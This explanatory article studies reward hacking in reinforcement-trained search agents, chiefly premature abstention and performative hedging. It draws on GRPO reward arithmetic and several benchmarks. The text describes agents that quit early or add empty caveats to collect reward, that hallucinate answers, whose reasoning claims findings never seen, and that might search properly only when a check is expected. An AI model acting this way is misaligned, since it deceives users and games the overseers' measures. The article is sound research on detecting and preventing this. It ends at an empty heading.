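# Premature abstention and performative hedging as reward hacks in search agents

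## How search agents are rewarded, and why designers began to pay for "not found"

A search agent is a language model that queries a search engine, reads the results, and decides when to stop and answer. Some give short answers to factual questions, while others, usually called deep research agents, write long reports with citations. Developers commonly train both kinds by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task several times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour that led to higher scores more likely.

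Designers must therefore decide how to score an agent that reports that it could not find the evidence. An answer such as "I don't know" or "insufficient evidence" is called an abstention. Training favours guessing if abstentions earn no reward, but if they do earn one, an agent can learn to collect it without doing the search. It may give up early (premature abstention), or it may fill a report with caveats and open questions that earn reward without informing the reader (performative hedging).

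### One question from start to finish

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) sets out a training recipe that many later projects copy or use as a baseline. Its instructions tell the model to reason first and, if it lacks knowledge, to write a query between two markers. Software detects the markers, runs the query and pastes the top results into the text, and the model continues from there. The loop ends when the model writes a final answer or reaches the maximum number of actions. This limit on search calls is called the search budget. The full record of a run, including the reasoning, queries, results and final output, is called a trajectory.

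In one trajectory published by Jin and colleagues, the question asks for the city and state where the singer behind Curious, a women's fragrance, was born. The agent's first query, "Curious fragrance information", returned an encyclopedia passage naming Britney Spears. Its second, "Britney Spears birthplace", returned a passage giving McComb, Mississippi. These results were enough to answer the question, but the agent ran a third query on the location of McComb, which Jin and colleagues interpret as self-verification, before answering "McComb, Mississippi". A comparison model that had learned to reason without a search engine misidentified the singer as Beyoncé and answered "Houston".

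### From a final answer to a training signal

In this recipe, a trajectory receives a reward of 1 if its final answer exactly matches the reference string and 0 otherwise, regardless of the quality of its queries or whether the search results support the answer. Exact matching is also crude. In another trajectory, the agent found a passage explaining that Weezer's self-titled first album is often called "The Blue Album", but it answered "Weezer" and failed because the reference answer was "The Blue Album". Some projects therefore use an F1 score, which gives partial credit for overlap between the answer and the reference.

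A training algorithm must then turn these scores into changes to the model. The one that recurs most often in work on abstention is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces to the DeepSeekMath project. For each question the model produces a group of attempts. Each attempt i receives a reward rᵢ, and GRPO converts the reward into an advantage:

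Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training then raises the probability of the text in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it for the rest. (Jin and colleagues exclude the retrieved passages from this step, since the model did not write them.) If two of eight attempts are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one is correct, its advantage rises to about +2.65, because dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all attempts score alike. If all eight receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the question does not shift the probabilities. The effect of rewarding an abstention therefore depends on the rewards for the other attempts at the same question.

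Exact matching is of no use for a long report, which has no single reference string. Here developers use a rubric: a list of weighted criteria that a second language model, the judge, marks as met or unmet. The basic formula comes from Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*. Each criterion has a weight w and a mark c, which is 1 if the judge considers the criterion met and 0 if not:

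R = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

The division keeps rewards comparable between tasks whose rubrics differ in length. Gunjal and colleagues used 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or scientific question, and gave "essential" criteria a weight of 1.0, "important" ones 0.7 and "optional" ones 0.3. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPRUBRIC*, applied the weighted average to agents that write research reports. Their judge grades each criterion from 0 to 4, and they rescale the grades to between 0 and 1. The rubric accounts for half of the total reward, and format, citation quality and use of the search tool account for the other half.

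Under a weighted average, a response that misses a critical criterion can make up the lost reward on easier ones (*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, 2026). With the weights above and one criterion of each type, a report that fails the essential criterion but meets the other two still earns 0.5.

Exact match and rubrics are both stand-ins for what designers want, and any stand-in invites reward hacks, which are behaviours that raise the measured reward without doing what the designers meant to encourage. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) similarly defines reward hacking as exploiting weaknesses in the evaluation instead of accomplishing the task. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) traces it to Goodhart's Law, the observation that an imperfect measure becomes unreliable when it is strongly optimised. Reward hacking does not require any intent to cheat, since GRPO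 reinforces whatever scored above the group's mean, regardless of why.

### Why guessing beats "I don't know"

Under exact-match grading, wrong answers and abstentions both score 0. A guess with probability p of being right scores p on average, so guessing is never worse than abstaining and is better whenever p is above zero. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove more generally that, whatever a test-taker believes about the correct answer, abstaining is never the best response to a grader that awards 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else. They note that a search engine does not change this, since such a grader still rewards guessing whenever the search fails to produce a confident answer. The tests developers use to compare models create the same incentive. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit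 for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit.

In a failed trajectory from *Search-R1*, for example, the agent was asked who directed a film with Steve Cochran and the actor who played Sheriff Roy Coffee in "Bonanza". It correctly identified the second actor as Ray Teal. It then sent the same query twice, got the same unhelpful passage both times, put the director Sam Peckinpah's name into another query, and answered "Sam Peckinpah". The reference answer was Louis King. The guess received a reward of 0, the same as an admission of failure would have, although the admission would have been far more useful to anyone relying on the output.

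GRPO doesn't teach a model to prefer abstaining over answering falsely when both earn the same reward. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang et al., 2025) illustrates this with a group of two attempts, one an abstention and the other a false answer. If the reward is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, both attempts earn −1, so neither has an advantage and the model learns nothing from the difference between them. If the group also includes a correct answer, the abstention and the false answer both score below the mean, and training makes both less likely. In the paper's runs with this reward, abstention quickly fell to nearly zero.

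Two studies have measured the loss in search agents. *BAPO* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, with the search agent from *ReSearch* (2025), which started as the same model and was trained through GRPO with a correctness-based reward. Both received 80 questions, 20 from each of four benchmarks, and a prompt inviting them to output "I DON'T KNOW" if they could not solve the question. The original model abstained on 15 questions (18.75%) and the trained one on three (reported as 3.65%, though the paper's accuracy and precision figures imply 3.75%). Accuracy rose from 41.25% to 51.25%. These rates imply that the trained model abstained twelve fewer times and gave eight more correct answers and four more wrong ones, which many users might consider acceptable. The sample is small, and the benchmarks supply an answer to every question, so the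 comparison cannot show what happens when the evidence does not exist.

Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) tested that case in *ECHOSPEC*. They allowed the agent to abstain and deleted the passages that supported the answers to a set of held-out questions from a Wikipedia corpus, which made abstention the correct output. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 47% of these questions. After at most 100 steps of training with the *Search-R1* recipe, on questions that all had answers, it abstained on between 3% and 14% across three runs. This is the stronger of the two measurements, because a missing abstention here is plainly an error. However, the 47% overstates how well the untrained model recognized missing evidence. Every model they tested abstained only 5 to 10 percentage points more often with the evidence deleted than with it in place, so much of the abstention that training removed had little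 to do with what the search found.

The effect also occurs outside search. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) gave models unanswerable math problems and found that standard reinforcement training could cut abstention rates by more than 80%.

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, trained search agents with an F1 reward, which again gives zero for both a missing answer and a wrong one. Some runs collapsed in the opposite direction, with the agent answering a much smaller share of questions while its accuracy on those it did answer stayed fairly stable. An agent that is rarely right has little incentive to answer when a wrong answer scores the same as none. Penalties of 0.1, one for skipping the search and one for withholding an answer, stopped the collapse. The argument from expected scores thus identifies the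 best policy under a reward, but it does not guarantee that training will reach that policy.

### Paying for abstention

Liu and colleagues want agents that admit failure because a confident false answer at the end of a long trajectory is hard for a user to check. One way to train such agents is to keep the reward unchanged and add questions that have no answer, for which abstention counts as correct. On the mathematics problems, a 10% share of unanswerable problems restored much of the lost abstention with little loss of accuracy. The results for search agents were far less predictable. *To Answer or to Abstain* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) made 30% of the training questions unanswerable. An agent without prior training in search then abstained on 52.2% of test questions, and its accuracy fell from 47.2% to 30.5%. An agent that had first learned from example searches barely responded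 to the unanswerable questions and abstained on 1.8% of test questions.

The more direct remedy is to score abstentions separately from false answers. Kalai and colleagues propose leaving abstentions at zero and subtracting points for errors, with the penalty stated in the instructions. Wei and colleagues built a three-level reward on the same principle: +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention, and −1 for a false answer. In the group of two described above, the abstention now has an advantage of +1 and the false answer −1. Wei and colleagues tested both the two-level and three-level rewards on Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, supplying it with retrieved passages. Averaged over four benchmarks, the two-level reward produced 52.2% correct and 47.7% false answers, with almost no abstentions. The three-level reward produced 44.4% correct and 18.8% false. Accuracy fell by about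 eight points and false answers by about 29, a trade-off that would be easy to defend in a field such as medicine.

Other designs reward abstention more. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes a reward of 1 for either a correct short answer or an explicit expression of uncertainty, and 0 for an error. Qwen3-8B rarely abstained before this training. Afterward, it abstained on 55.2% of PopQA, a set of factual questions, and its accuracy fell by less than 15% in relative terms.

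Rewarding abstention can bias a search agent toward abstaining, because abstaining also takes the least work. A multi-step search can fail at every step, whereas "insufficient evidence" takes one line. Zhang and colleagues call this bias "lazy refusal", and in one of their settings a fixed reward of only 0.05 led to abstention on 99.9% of questions. Premature abstention can also be less extreme. Suppose the agent with the Curious question runs its first query, reads the passage naming Britney Spears, and answers "insufficient evidence", although it has search budget left and one more query would have returned the birthplace. If abstentions are rewarded, this one earns as much as an abstention after a thorough search.

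Performative hedging is the counterpart of premature abstention in reports. Suppose an agent is writing a short report on the same fragrance, graded by a rubric that includes "acknowledges uncertainty". The agent retrieves a passage dating the release to September 2004, and no other result disagrees. Its report states the date as fact but ends with a paragraph warning that sources may differ on it and that further research is needed, and the judge marks the criterion as met.

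## What makes an abstention premature

The agent that gave up on the fragrance question after one query stopped too early, because a second query would have settled it. More generally, an abstention is premature if a competent continuation within the remaining search budget would probably have found the answer. With hₜ for the trajectory up to step t, and b for the number of search calls left, let

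V(hₜ, b) = the probability that a competent searcher, continuing from hₜ with at most b more calls, finds evidence that establishes the correct answer

An abstention at step t is premature if V(hₜ, b) is above one half. Suppose two facts are still missing, each takes one call to look up, and each call succeeds nine times in ten. Abstaining is premature with two calls left, since V is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, but not with one call left, since the agent can't look up both facts and V is zero.

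The threshold of one half is a convention. A user checking drug interactions might want the agent to keep searching even when the chance of success is much smaller. "Competent" is harder to define. Few of a weak agent's abstentions count as premature if the standard is what the same model would achieve by continuing, but nearly all do if the standard is an expert librarian. The model's own ability is the fairer standard for judging how training has changed its behavior, while the librarian's is more relevant to someone deciding whether to rely on the output.

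A model may remember an answer that it could not have found by searching. In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) hid every passage that contained the answers to 557 questions. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 still answered 37% of them correctly on average, from memory. Abstaining on those questions would not have been premature, because no further search could have produced the evidence.

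Unused budget does not make an abstention premature either. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, raised the number of searches allowed to OpenAI's o4-mini from 0 to 19. Accuracy on answerable questions peaked at around seven searches and levelled off, while correct abstention on unanswerable questions kept falling. These averages don't determine V for any single question, but they suggest that simply pushing agents to search longer makes them less likely to abstain when they should.

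### Reachable evidence and adequate search

To judge whether an abstention was premature, we need to know whether the evidence was within the agent's reach and, separately, whether the agent searched adequately, meaning that it tried the routes a competent searcher would try. We can't determine either from the words "insufficient evidence". In the fact-checking system that *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) examines, that verdict can come either from a judge model that abstained or from a validation rule that overrode the judge.

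| | Adequate search | Inadequate search |
|---|---|---|
| **Evidence within reach** | Mistaken abstention after a fair search | Premature abstention |
| **Evidence out of reach** | Justified abstention | Lucky abstention |

The fragrance example belongs in the top right cell, as does an agent that already has the evidence but fails to recognize it. In *Knowing What's Missing*, Jain and Garimella (2025) gave a model a passage saying that Metallica's 2004 earnings rose to $43.1 million thanks to a tour, and asked how much the band earned from the tour. The dataset treats the passage as sufficient, but the model judged it sufficient in one run and insufficient in another. Jain and Garimella therefore ask the model to name the missing information and have a second model look for it in the text, a check that a bare "insufficient evidence" would not allow.

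An agent can also search well and still miss evidence that exists. Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, asked AI tools to find articles containing the phrase "Spanish plume", the name of a weather pattern. One publisher offers the text of many older articles only as scanned images, so a search for the phrase cannot match anything inside them. If the only searches left are this unlikely to succeed, V is low and the abstention is mistaken but not premature. Sometimes, though, the agent has been unlucky and the next sensible query would have worked. The abstention is then premature by definition, even though the agent had decent grounds for stopping, because V depends on what the sources contain, which the agent can only estimate. Judging a single trajectory can therefore be unfair, and a pattern over many questions is better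 evidence.

When the evidence is out of reach and the search was adequate, the agent should abstain. The last case is harder to classify because the evidence is out of reach but the search was inadequate. Suppose an agent sends one vague query about a question that has no answer, then reports "insufficient evidence". The output is correct, and the abstention is not premature under the definition because no further search would have found an answer. But the agent had no good reason to stop when it did. A grader given only the final output still rewards it, which reinforces the habit of quitting after one query. That habit then leads the agent to abstain on other questions where the evidence exists. Detecting it requires either the trajectory or a matched question for which the evidence is available.

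### Repeated queries, paywalls and silent failures

Consider an agent that sends the same badly worded query ten times and then abstains. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the evidence exists and, if it does, each independent query has a 50% chance of finding it. After n failed queries, the probability that the evidence exists is

0.8 × 0.5ⁿ / (0.8 × 0.5ⁿ + 0.2)

One failed search lowers the probability that the evidence exists from 80% to 67%, five lower it to 11%, and ten lower it to 0.4%. But ten copies of the same query, sent to an index that returns the same results each time, count as one failure, so the agent should still put the probability at 67%.

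Rewording a query does not always help. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial databases, including a people-search service that returned 28,417 records for the job level "vp" and none for "vice_president", with no error message. In 94 runs that ended with zero rows, the model tried a different value in only 11, and none of the 11 recovered. One model tried "information security", then "security", then "cybersecurity", but the database's term was "it". (Li and colleagues are affiliated with the company whose platform they used.) A better next step is to repeat the query without the filter, which shows whether the filter or the data is at fault.

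Whether the ten-query abstention is premature depends on the budget. It is premature if the agent had twenty calls and a sensible rewording would probably have worked. If the budget was ten, V is zero by the end, and the agent's mistake was wasting the nine calls before it abstained. In both cases, a rule that credits abstentions after a minimum number of calls would credit this one. Models may use such a rule themselves. *DoGBench* (2026) cites a study, CaRT, showing that they can rely on the number of turns when deciding to stop, instead of checking for a decisive fact. The opposite mistake is to abandon a source after one useless result. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) points out that one such result is weak evidence that the source has failed.

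*AgentHeal* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) defines a resource as reachable if an agent can get to it from public entry points, such as search engines, without a prohibited action. Prohibited actions include solving a human-verification test on the user's behalf and extracting text hidden behind a paywall. Logging in with credentials that the user supplies is allowed. If the same version of a paywalled article is available elsewhere, for example in a university repository, the agent should find it there. If only a different version is available, such as a preprint, the agent may answer from that but must say so. If neither is available, it should abstain and name the barrier, and it may ask the user for access.

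An agent that abstains at the paywall without looking for another copy therefore risks missing one. Liu, Sun and colleagues tested this on simulated websites, presenting the same 225 requests with the page accessible, with the page blocked but a legitimate alternative available, and with no alternative. Reaching an alternative took 4.2 steps on average, usually too many for an agent with one or two calls left, but the tests allowed 60. Claude Haiku 5.5 correctly reported 88.0% of the cases with no alternative, the best result of 13 models, but it recovered the information in only 27.6% of the cases where an alternative existed, and it averaged fewer than ten steps on both. This looks like premature abstention, although some of the failures may have been wrong answers. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash recovered the information in 52.0% of the cases with an alternative and averaged more than 37 steps on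 those without one. The combined score for blocked requests doesn't show this difference. An agent that always abstained and named the barrier correctly would score 50% on them, above the 13 models' average of 43.7%.

Agents also differ in which articles they can reach. Of 102 "Spanish plume" articles, OpenAI's Codex found 42 without a university library login and 82 with one, while Anthropic's Claude Code found 15 without the login and 79 with it. One society makes its articles free after a year, but its website refused Claude Code's automated requests, so Claude Code found none of the society's 11 articles before the login, while Codex found eight. The same report of "no further articles" could therefore be justified for one agent and premature for another. An agent may also not notice a barrier. According to *VeriTrace* (2026), many restricted pages return a normal status code and a short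 teaser, so software has to detect the restriction from the page's text.

Tools can fail without any visible barrier. Visible failures are fairly easy to handle. *AgentAbstain* (2026), for example, does not count a rate limit or an authentication error as an abstention, because the agent has made no decision. After a silent failure, the agent receives what looks like a normal result. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) describes agents that treat incomplete results as sufficient and turn them into scientific claims. Ordinary search engines have a mild version of this problem, as Chandradevan and colleagues note, because they return their top-ranked passages even when nothing in the index answers the query.

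The abstention is not premature if the broken tool was the agent's only source, because continuing would not have helped. It may well be premature if a second tool or a differently built query would have exposed the fault. In both cases, the agent cannot conclude that the thing it was looking for does not exist. In the tests by Li and colleagues, the models told the user that it did not exist in 41% of the runs that ended with zero rows.

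A tool can also report a failure that did not happen. Chandradevan and colleagues modified a search tool so that it could return a message saying it had found nothing reliable. When the message was always accurate, Qwen3-32B abstained on 99.6% of one set of unanswerable questions, after an average of one search out of an allowed eight. With a less reliable detector, which wrongly reported a miss on about a third of the answerable questions in another set, the model's accuracy fell from 32% to 24%. Some of the lost answers were probably premature abstentions, but these were mainly the result of the tool's false reports rather than a fault in the agent.

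### "Not found yet" and "does not exist"

The same distinction appears in *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 900 research tasks, many of which ask for a complete list. An agent gets no signal that its list is complete, so it has to distinguish items it has not found yet from items that do not exist, and decide when to stop.

Saying that a search found nothing is a weaker claim than saying that the thing does not exist. A complete official register can support the stronger claim, and so can a source that contradicts a premise of the question. A failed search supports it only to the extent that the search would have found the thing if it existed. An agent that has found nothing should therefore usually report only that, and say where it looked.

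One published failure shows how hard it can be to classify an early stop. The task asked for US airports whose punctuality ranking had improved. GPT-5 Pro found an Excel file that supposedly held all the data, said it could not open the file, and stopped. Google's Gemini Deep Research Agent found the same data, went on to other sources and gave a partially correct answer. GPT-5 Pro would therefore have found something if it had continued, but perhaps not the whole answer. For lists, it makes more sense to ask whether the agent would probably have found substantially more of the list.

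Gupta and colleagues also report that the share of fully correct answers rose from 67.18% with one attempt to 85.71% with eight. The agent could evidently have found the evidence it needed for many of the tasks it failed. The increase is only indirect evidence of premature stopping, since the extra attempts started from scratch and many of the failures were wrong answers. The benchmark scores only the final list, which Gupta and colleagues acknowledge makes it hard to tell sound reasoning from a lucky guess.

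### How often agents quit early without being trained to

*HopRefusalBench* (Xie, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed count of how search agents handle unanswerable questions. Its 889 questions each take two to five reasoning steps and combine a flawed question with a chain of linked Wikipedia pages. One asks for the most valuable team in the same league as the team Bo Jackson currently plays for, although Jackson retired in the 1990s. Another asks for the official language of the country that will host the 2050 edition of a sports competition, which the agent must first identify as the Olympics. Of the 889 questions, 486 contain a false premise, 317 ask for something nobody knows, and 86 leave out a necessary detail. The flaw may come at the beginning, middle or end of the chain.

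Ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, received the questions with no hint that they could abstain. They could make up to eight searches of a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, each returning three documents. A judge model then sorted the runs into six outcomes:

| Outcome | What the agent did | Share of runs, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct abstention | Declined, asked for clarification or qualified its response, and identified the real flaw | 13.8–42.9% |
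| Halt on a solvable earlier step | Gave up on a sound part of the chain | At most 4.2% for this and the next two outcomes together |
| Wrong reason | Declined for a specific but incorrect reason | (included above) |
| Vague reason | Declined without locating the problem | (included above) |
| Hallucinated answer | Answered as if the question were sound | 26.1–72.7% |
| Exhausted budget | Used all eight searches and produced no final output | 0.1–54.8% |

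The best result, 42.9%, came from Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, an open model from Alibaba. The models' main difficulty was committing to an abstention. When they abstained, they gave the right reason in 84.7–98.4% of cases. GLM-5.1 abstained correctly on only 13.8% of the questions, yet it identified the flaw in 123 of its 125 abstentions.

Nine of the ten models abstained correctly less often with search than without it. Depending on the model, search overturned between 20.4% and 67.3% of the abstentions that had been correct without it. Kimi-K2.5 identified the false premise about Bo Jackson when it had no search tool. After seven searches, it took Jackson's role as an ambassador for the Chicago White Sox to mean that he played for the team, and answered the question. Models did best on false premises, which a document can contradict directly, and worst on missing details, where the highest score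 was 11.6%. They also did better when the flaw came at the end of the chain, where no later steps could lead them to continue.

Xie, Sun and colleagues use a strict rule to determine when an agent had enough evidence to abstain. The agent must have retrieved text that contradicts the premise, reveals the missing detail or establishes that the answer is unknown, or it must have stated the flaw itself. Sparse results, general uncertainty and repeated failed searches do not count. The rule separates "not found yet" from "does not exist", which suits questions that are flawed in themselves. It would be too strict for a sound question whose supporting passages have been deleted from the corpus. No document will show that those passages are missing, so the agent has only its failed searches to go on, and whether its abstention is premature depends on how good those searches were.

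In these models, which had no training for the benchmark, answering anyway and searching until the budget ran out were far more common than quitting early. The outcome closest to premature abstention is halting on an earlier step that was solvable. In a human check of 86 responses, the judge caught only 54.5% of these cases, its lowest rate for any outcome. Xie, Sun and colleagues attribute the errors mainly to confusion with other faulty abstentions, so the combined ceiling of 4.2% is more trustworthy than a separate figure. The set-up may have encouraged answering, since the prompt did not mention abstention and the models ran with explicit thinking switched off. About one in ten manually checked questions also failed the quality criteria.

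The larger limitation is that every question in the benchmark is unanswerable. An agent that always abstained would lose no points for doing so, provided it named the right flaws. The results therefore cannot show how often these models give up on questions they could have answered. They do suggest that search agents do not have a strong tendency to abstain by default, and that when an agent does, its training is a reasonable place to look for the cause.

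### Whether a "hack" requires intent

Calling premature abstention a reward hack implies that training made quitting more common by rewarding it, whether or not the agent meant to fool the grader.

Exact-match training can substantially change how often an agent abstains, even though it isn't designed to. Besides the fall on questions whose evidence was missing, Yang and colleagues found that the released *Search-R1* agent abstained 5 to 15 percentage points less often than its base model on all seven question sets they tried. When Chandradevan and colleagues gave a *Search-R1* agent their modified tool, the agent abstained on fewer than 1% of the unanswerable questions, even when every search returned a message that nothing reliable had been found. Its training had never rewarded "unknown", whereas the small fixed reward for abstaining that Zhang and colleagues tried increased abstention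 just as strongly.

Reserving the word "hack" for deliberate exploitation would require establishing intent, which is hard because a model's written reasoning may not describe what happened. In 72% of the *Search-R1* agent's wrong answers after the tool reported nothing, the reasoning described a finding that the agent had never seen. It is still worth looking for intent when choosing a remedy, because an agent that reasons about its grader might search properly whenever it expects a check and quit early otherwise, which makes it more dangerous than one that quits early out of habit.

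Training pressure is easier to test. Developers can train the same model twice on the same questions, change only the credit for abstaining, and compare how often each version quits when a good continuation is available. Without this comparison, early quitting may just reflect a limitation of the model or its tools. For example, GPT-5 Pro's stop at the Excel file may have been premature, but Gupta and colleagues classify it as a tool limitation and report nothing that ties it to a reward.

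## Why a reward for abstaining can make giving up the best policy

Suppose a search agent has finished searching, and its best answer has probability p of being right. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention r, answering earns p on average, so the agent earns more by abstaining only when p is below r. With r = 0.05, even an answer with a one-in-ten chance of being right earns more on average than abstaining.

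Under the alternative that Kalai and colleagues propose, abstentions earn 0 and a wrong answer costs a penalty λ. Answering then earns

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−λ) = p(1 + λ) − λ

which is above zero only if p > λ/(1 + λ). A penalty of 0.1 puts this threshold at about 9%, and a penalty of 1, which Wei and colleagues used, puts it at 50%. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, trace the rule to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on when a recognition system should reject an input instead of classifying it.

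The two designs are the same rule on different scales. Adding λ to every reward and then dividing by 1 + λ turns the penalty into a fixed reward of r = λ/(1 + λ) for abstaining, and neither step changes which choice is better.

### How a cost per search widens the range

Before this last decision, the agent can also search again. *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) analyses a similar choice for models that reason in text and can abstain at any point. Under its rule, a model abstains as soon as the expected reward from continuing falls below the reward for abstaining. The paper proves that a model that follows this rule and knows the expected reward exactly earns at least as much on average as the same model without the option to abstain.

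For a search agent, suppose one more search would find the answer with probability s and costs c. If the search fails, the agent can still abstain. Searching then earns s + (1 − s)r − c on average, which is more than r only if

s > c / (1 − r)

If searches carry no penalty, an agent that can recognize a good answer should take any chance of finding one, however large r is, because it can still collect r afterwards if the search fails. For such an agent, a reward for abstaining can make early quitting the best policy when combined with a penalty for searching, but not by itself. The effect grows when the answer needs several searches in a row. The table assumes a penalty of 0.1 per search and shows how likely the whole search must be to succeed before searching is better than abstaining immediately.

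| Searches needed | r = 0 | r = 0.05 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10% | 11% | 20% | 50% |
| Two, equally likely to succeed | 14% | 15% | 31% | 100% |

When abstaining earns r = 0.8, an agent that needs two searches gains nothing from them even if both are certain to work, because together they cost 0.2 and a correct answer earns only 0.2 more than abstaining. Premature abstention is then the best policy under this reward. At r = 0.05, each search would have to cost almost half as much as a correct answer earns for this to be true.

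Continuing to search can lower an agent's expected reward even without an explicit penalty, because a longer trajectory has more chances to overrun a length limit or end without an answer. When Yang and colleagues ran an agent released by Zhang and colleagues on 507 questions with the evidence deleted, the agent hit a length limit in 13.6% of the runs and requested a fifth search, exceeding its budget of four, in another 59.6%.

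### What fixed rewards did in training

Zhang and colleagues used fixed rewards as baselines for their own method, which adjusts the reward to each question. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 5,000 multi-step questions, with a copy of Wikipedia to search. Some runs began directly from that model ("from scratch"). Others had a warm start, in which the model first learned to imitate 5,000 successful search trajectories from a larger model. The results below are averages over three benchmarks.

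| Start | r | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 0 | 49.3% | 1.7% | 49.0% |
| From scratch | 0.05 | 0.0% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| From scratch | 0.10 | 0.0% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| From scratch | 0.20 | 0.0% | 92.1% | 7.9% |
| Warm start | 0 | 55.2% | 1.2% | 43.6% |
| Warm start | 0.20 | 48.8% | 23.9% | 27.3% |
| Warm start | 0.40 | 46.9% | 33.8% | 19.3% |
| Warm start | 0.60 | 43.8% | 42.1% | 14.1% |
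| Warm start | 0.80 | 42.6% | 44.1% | 13.3% |

The answering threshold cannot explain the collapse during training from scratch. At r = 0.05, the agent that always abstained earned 0.05 per question, while the agent trained without a reward for abstaining would have earned about 0.49 by answering. Training therefore led to a policy that was far from the best. A larger reward did not produce more abstention either, as the abstention rate was slightly lower at r = 0.20 than at r = 0.05.

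After a warm start, the agent responded gradually to changes in r but followed the threshold only loosely. Raising r from 0 to 0.2 increased the abstention rate by 22.7 percentage points and reduced the share of questions answered correctly by 6.4 points. If the two agents were otherwise alike, about 28% of the new abstentions replaced a correct answer. That is above the 20% threshold, so at least some of those questions were worth answering. At r = 0.8, the agent instead answered too often. It should have answered only when it was more than 80% likely to be right, but only 74.7% of its answers were correct.

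The other baseline was the training mix with unanswerable questions, on which abstaining earned 1. If the agent cannot tell these from the rest and they make up a share u of the mix, always abstaining earns u and always answering earns (1 − u)p. Abstaining wins when

p < u / (1 − u)

This threshold is 11% when 10% of the questions are unanswerable, 25% when 20% are, and 43% when 30% are. When the agent was trained from scratch, its abstention rate on the benchmarks rose from 0.5% with no unanswerable questions to 6.0%, 29.3% and 52.2% at these three shares. At the 30% share, it abstained on 75.1% of MuSiQue, the hardest of the three benchmarks, and on 36.7% of HotpotQA, the easiest.

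The calculation fits the warm-started agent less well. When trained without unanswerable questions, the agent answered only 37.8% of MuSiQue correctly, below the 43% threshold. Yet when 30% of its training questions were unanswerable, it still abstained on only 1.7% of MuSiQue, probably because the trajectories it had imitated contained no abstentions, so there were few for training to reinforce.

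### How GRPO discards the size of the reward

Yang and colleagues prove a result about GRPO that may explain why 0.05 was enough. Take a group of eight attempts at one question, with seven wrong answers and one abstention. The mean reward is r/8, so the abstention is 7r/8 above the mean and each wrong answer is r/8 below it. The standard deviation is about 0.33r. Dividing by it gives the abstention an advantage of +2.65 and each wrong answer −0.38, whatever the size of r. A penalty λ for wrong answers cancels in the same way. More generally, with k abstentions and G − k wrong answers in a group of G, the advantages are

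abstention: +√((G − k)/k)  wrong answer: −√(k/(G − k))

An abstention worth 0.05 is therefore reinforced as strongly as a single correct answer among seven wrong ones. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) reports the same effect with a different small reward, given for accurate predictions. When every attempt in a group failed the task, GRPO scaled the small reward up to full size, and training collapsed in every run across a tenfold range of reward sizes.

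One correct attempt changes the picture. If the group contains six wrong answers, one abstention with r = 0.05 and one correct answer, the mean reward is 0.131 and the standard deviation 0.329. The advantages are then

- correct answer: +2.64
- abstention: −0.25
- wrong answer: −0.40

Training now makes abstaining less likely. The size of r matters again because dividing by the standard deviation removes the overall scale of the rewards but preserves their proportions, as *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) shows for a related training method. With three reward levels, the proportion between r and 1 therefore remains. In any mixed group, an abstention has a positive advantage exactly when r is higher than the share of correct answers among the other attempts. The answering threshold therefore applies within each group, with the share of correct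 answers in a few attempts replacing the true probability p.

Small groups make that substitute unreliable, and dividing by the standard deviation biases the errors towards abstaining. Suppose each attempt to answer has a 10% chance of being right, twice the 5% threshold at r = 0.05. In a group with one abstention and seven attempts, all seven attempts fail 48% of the time, and the abstention's advantage is then +2.65. When any succeed, its advantage is usually only slightly negative. Its average advantage over all outcomes is about +1.1, so training favours abstaining even though answering earns twice as much reward on average. The average advantage turns negative only when the chance of being right reaches about 24%, or about 16% in groups of sixteen. If GRPO subtracted the mean but did not divide by the standard deviation, it would turn negative at the 5% threshold.

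The distortion grows as abstention spreads. Che and colleagues analyse the stage at which a group rarely contains more than one attempt to answer. That attempt's advantage is +√(G − 1) if it is right and −√(G − 1) if it is wrong, regardless of the penalty, so training encourages answering only when p is above 50%. With a penalty of 0.1, this raises the threshold from the intended 9% to 50%. With a penalty of 4.5, it lowers the threshold from 82% to 50%, which encourages guesses the penalty was meant to prevent. A penalty of 1 is unaffected because its threshold is already 50%. Che and colleagues offer this as one reason why the three-level reward used by Wei and colleagues did not lead to runaway abstention.

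### Checking the explanation

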